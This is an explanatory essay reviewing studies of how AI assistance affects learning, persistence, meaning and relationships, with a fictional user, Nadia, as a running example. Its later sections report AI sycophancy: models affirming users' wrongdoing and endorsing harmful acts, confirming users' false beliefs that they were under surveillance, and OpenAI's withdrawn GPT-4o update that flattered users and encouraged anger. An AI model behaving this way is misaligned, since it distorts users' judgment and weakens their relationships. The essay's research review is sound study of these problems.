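### Difficulties that help people learn

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learning but help people remember. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, recalling an answer instead of rereading it, and attempting an answer before seeing the right one. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* explains that such obstacles may lower performance during practice while improving later recall and the ability to use the material elsewhere. Studying that feels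 easy tends to make people overestimate what they know.

Suppose two students have twenty Spanish words to learn. One reads the list with its translations five times and feels confident. The other covers the translations, tries to recall them, and gets half of them wrong. The second student has a less pleasant evening but will probably remember more words next week. The difficulty is desirable because the student is practising recall, which is the skill they need.

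If an app asked both students for a rating that evening, rereading would probably get the higher one. The gap may narrow with time. According to *Dealing with Desirable Difficulties*, harder study methods feel most difficult when they are new, and students who keep using them, with some guidance, start to feel less strain and notice that they are learning. A rating after a month might therefore be much fairer, provided the student hadn't already switched to an easier app.

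### What happens when the help goes away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of AI help with mathematics among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had only traditional resources. The students practised in four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic, and then took a test without AI.

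During practice, students with GPT Base earned about 44 marks, and students with GPT Tutor about 68, for every 30 earned by the control group. On the later test, students who had used GPT Base earned about 25 marks for every 30 earned by the control group. The hints in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm.

The Hechinger Report says that students with the plain chatbot did not realise it had made them learn less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the test, which they had not. A developer who looked only at practice marks and students' opinions would have concluded that both chatbots were teaching mathematics. GPT Tutor's results are also a little disappointing for anyone who hopes to design chatbots that help students learn, since its students scored about the same on the test as students who had no AI.

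Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

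The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three each compared with one for those using AI, and had to fix them themselves. Both groups said they enjoyed the task a good deal, so asking about enjoyment would not have revealed the problem. The groups differed on how much they thought they had learned, and some people in the AI group said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

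Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| How they used it | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
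| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The slowest group learned the least, so taking longer isn't what teaches people. Those who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. This fits the idea that Nadia benefits from working out what she is angry about, not from typing. However, the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious.

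### Do people give up sooner?

The commentary's claim about habit needs a different kind of evidence, because someone can learn less from a task and still be just as willing to try the next one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

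| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. The second trial fixed this with a short test before the AI appeared. The AI group still gave about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people, but the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

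In that trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same beforehand, but on only three easy fraction problems, which are a poor measure of how much they cared.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. A less worrying possibility is that participants reasonably saw little point in solving the next fraction problem by hand after watching a machine solve eleven, since they earned the same whether or not their answers were right. They might still work hard at something that mattered to them.

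Nobody in these trials was tested again the following day or week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about all three studies, so they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. The study also found that people's scores with AI overstated what they could do without it, which is a good reason not to measure skill by assisted performance.

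### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments found that AI improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about and writing an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Students who could use AI scored about 63% on a test taken without it, compared with 56% for students who couldn't. A week later they were still about five points ahead. They also enjoyed the session more and guessed fairly accurately how much AI had helped them.

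This is probably because AI took over a different part of the work. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and the test was about what they had read. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base could do the same mathematics that students would later have to do alone. Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other experiments, which showed an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many used specially designed tutors, so the average isn't a good guide to ordinary chatbots. The losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner.

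A larger trial in Argentina also found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from a boss about a business problem, with or without AI. They then had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had worked alone, and among people with less education, AI users did slightly better. Among AI users, heavy use was associated with much better later answers only when people had also put sustained effort into the task. The questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the trial doesn't show whether they could solve a new one.

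On this evidence, the commentary's claim holds in fewer cases than its title suggests. AI seems most likely to hinder learning when it does the task people are trying to learn, but it can give them more time to learn by doing their other tasks.

### Does effort make life more meaningful?

Even if Nadia is content never to learn anything from her quarrels, the commentary's argument implies that dealing with them herself would make her friendship mean more to her. This claim relies heavily on work by one of the commentary's own authors. In *Experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning*, Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) found that adding friction to pointless tasks increased people's sense of purpose and meaning, up to a point. People also find prose they wrote themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT helped them write, and want as much money for their own mediocre writing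 as for the more polished assisted version.

These results have to be reconciled with people's tendency to avoid effort. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. Many psychological theories treat effort as inherently unpleasant and hold that people put up with it for a reward. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* argues instead that people weigh the drawbacks of effort against its benefits and will keep working as long as the result seems worth it. On either view, it isn't surprising that people paid a flat fee to write code would take a shortcut.

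People can also come to like effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) rewarded some of their 194 participants for trying hard at a mental task. On a later task with no reward, those people showed more activity in the muscle that produces a smile, just after exerting themselves. This gives some support to the idea that people can acquire a habit of effort, although a small facial movement in a laboratory doesn't show that they enjoy hard work in general. Across the studies in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, people who were interested in mathematics felt less tired after mathematical tasks even when they had put in more effort, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.17).

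A sceptic will say that people talk themselves into finding effort meaningful because they don't like to think they have wasted their time. *Effort-Optimized Intervention Model* describes experiments in which people who had to put more effort into an assignment later saw it as more meaningful, and others in which people who paid more for a placebo found it more helpful. The higher price didn't improve the placebo, and the extra effort may likewise not have made the assignment any more worthwhile.

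This explanation probably accounts for much of the meaning people find in pointless tasks, which offer few other sources of it. It works less well for judgments about other people, because someone judging a stranger has no wasted effort of their own to justify. According to the commentary, people say they would prefer an easy life, but consistently rate lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better. They may just be repeating a social ideal, though, and American survey respondents gave that ideal less weight when they ranked the enjoyment of challenge last of 108 aspects of their own lives.

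Even a sense of meaning that people have talked themselves into might be good for them. A hedonist would count it if it feels good, while an objective-list theorist would ask whether the task was worth doing. But if people can talk themselves into it, reported meaning would be a poor target for an AI system. If any moderate obstacle raises the score, a system could raise Nadia's by putting pointless obstacles in her way, so reported meaning would be just as easy to exploit as the proxy it replaced.

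### Difficulty or choice?

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research and finds that retired and unemployed people usually don't both suffer from being out of work. Since both groups have lost the daily demands of a job, this suggests that those demands aren't what makes life go well.

| Group | How their lives tend to go |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | Lower life satisfaction and worse mental health, even allowing for lost income, though day-to-day mood is often about the same |
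| Retired by choice | High life satisfaction, usually with little change on leaving work |
| Forced to retire | Worse physical and mental wellbeing than those who chose it, even allowing for health and income |

About 20–30% of workers feel they were forced to retire. They have given up the same work as people who chose to retire, so the difference in how the two groups fare suggests that choice matters. Similarly, a study of mothers found that those who were at home but wanted a job adjusted worst, even worse than those who wanted to be at home but had to work for the money.

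Choice doesn't explain everything. When unemployed people in Germany reached retirement age and stopped counting as unemployed, they became noticeably more satisfied with their lives. They hadn't chosen to grow older, and their income and daily routine had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence of how much social norms matter.

Unemployment brings its own difficulties, such as money worries, rejections and a job search that may last years, so these comparisons can't show what happens to people who lose only difficulty. Retirees are closer to that, but many take up something demanding. Older people who volunteer tend to be more satisfied and have a stronger sense of purpose, and one or two hours a week seems to be enough. In American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners also kept working after their win, though many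 in Sweden used the money to work shorter hours or take unpaid leave.

The pattern suggests that most people want some demanding activity but do well with much less of it than a full-time job provides, especially if they can choose the activity. An assistant that quietly removed every demand from Nadia's life would therefore probably serve her badly, as would anyone who restored those demands without asking her.

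### When losing a skill makes someone worse off

Retirement has a drawback that retirees' satisfaction ratings hardly reflect. Studies comparing countries with different retirement rules find that retiring early causes a substantial drop in cognitive ability. Yet in large American surveys, more than 90% of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. They may be overlooking a real loss, or they may no longer need or care about the abilities that faded.

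Losing a skill is often harmless. Most people can't shoe a horse, and they aren't worse off for it. If Nadia forgets how to do long division, she can use a calculator, and none of her plans depend on doing it by hand. She can use the time she would have spent practising for something she likes better.

Some skills matter because people value them for their own sake. An amateur pianist gains little from a machine that plays the piano for him, even if it plays better, because he wanted to play. Other skills matter because later ones build on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. A sixty-year-old accountant who lets a machine handle her fractions doesn't face that risk.

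People also need some skill to tell whether the help is any good. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to check AI-written code. This will matter less as AI systems make fewer mistakes, at least where a program can test the result. It will still matter for Nadia's messages, because only she can judge whether a message expresses what she means, and she has to know what she means first.

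A person without a skill also depends on whoever supplies it. Chan and colleagues write that when couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. The arrangement may have suited them well for thirty years, but it left them badly placed when the marriage ended. Someone who relies on an assistant for every difficult conversation is in a similar but milder position if the company raises its prices or changes how the assistant behaves.

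Someone who never acquired a skill may find it hardest to judge the loss. The accountant remembers doing the sums herself and can decide that she doesn't miss it. If Nadia had used an assistant for every quarrel since she was twelve, she would have no memory of handling one herself, so her contentment would be weaker evidence that she had lost nothing. She might discover the loss only when her friend telephoned in distress and she had to answer without a draft.

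## Do people approve most of the AI replies that serve them worst?

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant whether she was wrong to press her friend for the money. The assistant could tell her that she had every right to, or it could ask whether her friend was short of money at the time. She would probably rate the first reply higher. Training on ratings would then teach the assistant to give more replies like the first, even if that reply made her less willing to reconcile with her friend.

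### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with people on questions like Nadia's. The study examined whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. By this standard, an assistant can be sycophantic even while contradicting the user, as it would be if Nadia wrote that she thought she had behaved badly and it answered that she did what was right for her.

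People affirmed the user's action in 39% of requests for everyday advice, and the models did so 48% more often. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer of each post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

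Across all the questions, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit voters' rate of zero. For the advice questions and the harmful acts, the rates cover only replies that took a clear position. A typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models.

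People flatter each other too. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to the journal *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say the right comparison depends on the AI's role. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. If Nadia would otherwise have asked a loyal sister, the assistant may be no more biased than her sister would have been.

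### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person online voters had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people recalled a real quarrel they'd had and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

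| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. One possible reason is that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

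Participants still preferred the agreeable replies. They rated these 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. In the live chats, quality ratings differed by only about half a point out of seven. But training can amplify a small preference, as in the earlier example where the assistant sent Nadia the best-scoring of eight replies.

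Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much. Replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called the sycophantic AI "fair" or "honest". Its restrained wording may have contributed to that impression. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The AI answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

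Meng also warns in the letter that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues had varied tone separately from content and found that a warm tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So an assistant can be kind to Nadia without telling her she is right. Agreement also raised people's trust in the AI's integrity by less when the tone was warm. But people still liked agreement, so a company that reduced it might lose some users.

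The experiments don't show whether the agreeable replies made people stubborn or the critical ones made them contrite, because they included no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise, for instance to a partner who had lied to them. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem if one accepts the voters' verdict. All three experiments measured what people intended just after one conversation, so they don't show that any friendship suffered.

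### Why disagreement may be worth having

The psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* to accompany the experiments. She argues that people are never perfectly attuned, so they misunderstand and criticise each other, and that this teaches them how their behaviour affects others. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Someone who always hears that they were right gets distorted feedback and gradually becomes worse at dealing with people. According to the Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*, Perry thinks the risk is greatest for young or isolated people, who have fewer other sources of correction.

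The experiments support the first part of this argument, that agreement can make someone less ready to take responsibility. They don't test whether people lose the skill of handling conflict, which would take much longer to find out. Criticism also has to be roughly accurate to teach anything useful. A woman whose husband blames her for everything may learn to apologise when she has done nothing wrong. An assistant that took her side might give her more accurate feedback than he does.

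The critical replies in the experiments also came from AI, so an AI can supply some of the disagreement that Perry values, but not all of it. Nadia's assistant can ask what her friend would say about the loan, but it hears only Nadia's account, and the friend may remember a promise that Nadia has forgotten.

### What users of Claude approved of

Experiments can't show how often such conversations happen or how people rate them outside a study. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude read the conversations so that no researcher had to, and its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

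They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. An assistant could give Nadia an inaccurate belief by telling her, based on one text message, that her friend is a narcissist. It could distort her value judgments by declaring that self-respect matters more than friendship, if she accepted this without asking herself whether she agreed. It could lead her to act in a way that doesn't fit her values by writing an ultimatum that she sends although it isn't what she wants to say.

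This definition leaves out much of what the experiments on skill measured. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to see things accurately or to act on their values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly recorded the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. For the ratings, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

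| What the AI could distort | Severe potential in ordinary use | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle, like Nadia's, are much riskier than most. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

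Users mostly asked for this treatment. They asked whether they were wrong or what to write, and they seldom objected to the answer. In some conversations, the AI wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, specifying the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. The high ratings may therefore reflect a genuine wish to hand decisions over, a possibility Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. That wish is sometimes sensible. They say that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment, and exact instructions may serve a frightened person well.

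### Regret and false belief

The ratings fell when the conversation showed that people had acted on the AI's moral judgments or scripts. Users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had been blocked or rejected, or had made the quarrel worse.

People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings. Some became convinced that the police or intelligence services were watching them, and the AI had confirmed their suspicions. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and confronted people they suspected. Most still held these beliefs when they wrote, so they had no reason to blame the assistant.

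The contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified each kind of case. They used regret as one of the main signs that a script or a moral judgment had led someone astray. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so this method nearly guaranteed low ratings. For false beliefs, the signs included actions based on the belief, which needn't involve regret. Nadia would not appear among the regretful users if she sent the ultimatum, lost her friend and either never mentioned it to the assistant or decided that the friendship had been worthless anyway.

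Still, the contrast suggests that a rating can reflect a harm if the person has noticed it by the time they give the rating. If Nadia wrongly comes to believe that her friend was using her, waiting a month to ask for a rating won't help unless something in that month changes her mind.

The data don't show that disempowerment caused the flagged conversations' high ratings. People who talk about their troubles may be grateful to any patient listener, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to rely on their own judgment. The ratings also applied to whole conversations and came from users who chose to give feedback, which people tend to do when a conversation went very well or very badly. Similar patterns appeared across different subjects, so the choice of subject is less likely to explain the result.

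Hearing only one side of a story also makes it hard to judge whether a belief is false. A woman who says her partner is manipulating her may be right, in which case an AI that agreed with her would have helped. *When AI Colludes* cautiously concludes that users reward some interactions that could distort their view of reality, but that the study didn't show that users were misled.

The study also does not show that the replies that serve people worst get the highest approval. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings of flagged conversations with the average for all rated conversations, and grouped moderate cases with severe ones. A correct answer to a tax question may well get a higher rating than any flagged conversation.

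The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been relying on AI more for personal decisions. But users probably also had fewer basic failures to complain about as models improved, and that alone would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

### Does a preference model reward such replies?

Companies don't usually train an assistant on thumbs-up alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invited the AI to take over a judgment or decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference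 model scored highest from larger and larger groups of them.

The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the preference model had more replies to select from. If the model had tended to score them above other replies, their share should have grown, as the share of finished messages did in Nadia's case.

This is evidence against the idea that training on human preferences inevitably pushes assistants to take over people's decisions. A preference model that also learns about honesty may pick up something that a thumbs-up misses. But the model didn't steer the assistant away from disempowering replies, even when better ones were available. This kind of scoring would probably not change an assistant that already tends to make Nadia's decisions for her.

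The test is also limited because it used invented prompts and one company's preference model. Picking the best of 32 replies is weak optimisation compared with a full course of reinforcement learning. The AI that classified the replies also sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", which may make little difference to someone who will follow the advice anyway.

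### The GPT-4o update

A company can also let approval decide which model it releases. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined a thumbs-up reward with changes to how the model used memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that they all contributed to the sycophancy when combined. The thumbs-up reward probably increased it, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

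Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. None of the formal launch tests measured sycophancy, and their results looked good. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user trial than to its testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The new model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

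The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account fits the worry about approval well, but it gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from it whether the thumbs-up reward alone would have caused the problem. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised its mistake. People may enjoy a few flattering replies and then tire of them, or a small trial may miss what many more users notice.

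Users' complaints protect better against flattery when users can recognise it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many people didn't recognise it and thought the AI that agreed with them was objective. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on its testers' judgment even when trials with users look good, so its staff may sometimes have to withhold a model that users prefer.

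## What happens to people after weeks of agreeable AI?

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after one conversation. Nadia has used her assistant for two years, during which her friend, her sister and her colleagues have all had chances to tell her she was wrong. They may have undone any effect the assistant's flattery had on her judgment, or she may have come to find them tiring compared with the assistant. Since late 2025, several research groups have reported studies that followed participants for weeks and found small changes in how people feel about others and about AI, but hardly any change in general mood.

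### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies that used GPT-4o and included 3,075 Americans. They instructed a sycophantic version to support whatever view the user expressed. A neutral version set out several perspectives, and a second pass removed any validating phrases from its replies. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

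The first three studies involved at most one conversation. People said they wanted understanding and validation more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information roughly equally from both. The sycophantic AI gave more understanding and validation than the neutral one, but no more information. After talking to it, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

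The main study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 adults. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on subjects like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it could do harm. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one, and the feeling grew over time, even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. Users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to someone close to them.

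People who used the agreeable AI also rated their real-world social interactions less satisfying, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for people with the neutral version, though they spent just as much time with others.

The difference of 0.19 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction question in advance, but only as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the inclination to seek advice from the AI clearly differed between the groups. People with the sycophantic version were no less humble about their opinions, felt no less understood by other people, and did not rate themselves higher against the average person. With this many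 measures, one or two differences will often appear by chance, so somebody should repeat the satisfaction result before anyone relies on it.

It is also unclear which version caused the difference. The sycophantic version may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or it may equally have changed nothing while the neutral version made people more satisfied, for instance by pointing out what Nadia's friend might be thinking. A fourth group had no conversations and answered only the first and last surveys, but the main paper compares social satisfaction only between versions of the AI.

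Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that being understood effortlessly by an AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. People with a narrower gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives, but this is only a correlation. A woman having a bad month with her husband would also report a narrow gap and low satisfaction.

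In an additional study of 1,099 people, sycophantic conversations did not make users blame the person they were complaining about more than neutral conversations did. This counts against another possible explanation, that the AI turned users against the people they complained about. It also makes it more likely that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical replies, although the two teams asked different questions.

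In the last study, 500 people chatted briefly with all three versions, unlabelled, and picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may have been reasonable, since someone who wants comfort after a bad day has a good reason to choose the AI that gives it.

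### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may check their phone more often every year and enjoy it less. A user's star rating of an assistant is mostly evidence of liking, while their number of visits is closer to evidence of wanting.

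Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the two separate when an AI behaves like a friend. They needed to vary its friendliness by degrees, and did so by changing the model's internal workings. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers trained a second list, v, called a steering vector, which shifts those numbers towards friendlier replies. The model then continues from

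h + λv,

where λ sets the dose. At λ = +1, the model joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it was the ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Users can't easily talk a model out of a change like this, as they sometimes can with written instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about political issues.

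After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. About half of that drop came from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding ones. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting gap nearly threefold. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the relationship-avoiding ones.

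Meanwhile, the signs of wanting grew. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, so it may reflect that loss more than a steadily deepening attachment.

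The researchers also sorted people by how their own liking and wanting had changed over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

They describe the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence, because small random changes in people's answers would also produce this pattern in some of them. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal instead of political, it was about one more for every 11 people.

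Kirk and colleagues also let people spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to an AI only once, a month earlier. But the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random, and on average people were no more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions than to the formal ones.

Being sad at a parting isn't a harm in itself. Nadia would be sad if her friend moved away because the friendship gave her so much. So it matters whether people got anything lasting from the AI. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking versions had neither better nor worse emotional or social health than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough that an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation is unlikely. The friendly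 versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about one's troubles every weekday may do less good than talking about something else.

The two studies had conflicting results on one point. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on, while Kirk and colleagues' felt less so, most of all with the friendlier versions. The models, subjects and questions all differed, so it isn't clear why.

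### Following an AI's advice

An agreeable AI could also affect people's lives through what it persuades them to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

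People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. Even when the advice was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have large consequences, more than 60% said they had acted on it. This could reflect a worrying loss of judgment, or the advice could have been sensible. A second model screened every message and flagged only 0.09% as containing potentially harmful advice, which the researchers blocked. The figures are also self-reported, and some people may have counted things they already meant to do.

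Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups' wellbeing was about the same. People who had followed the advice had improved more than people who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better.

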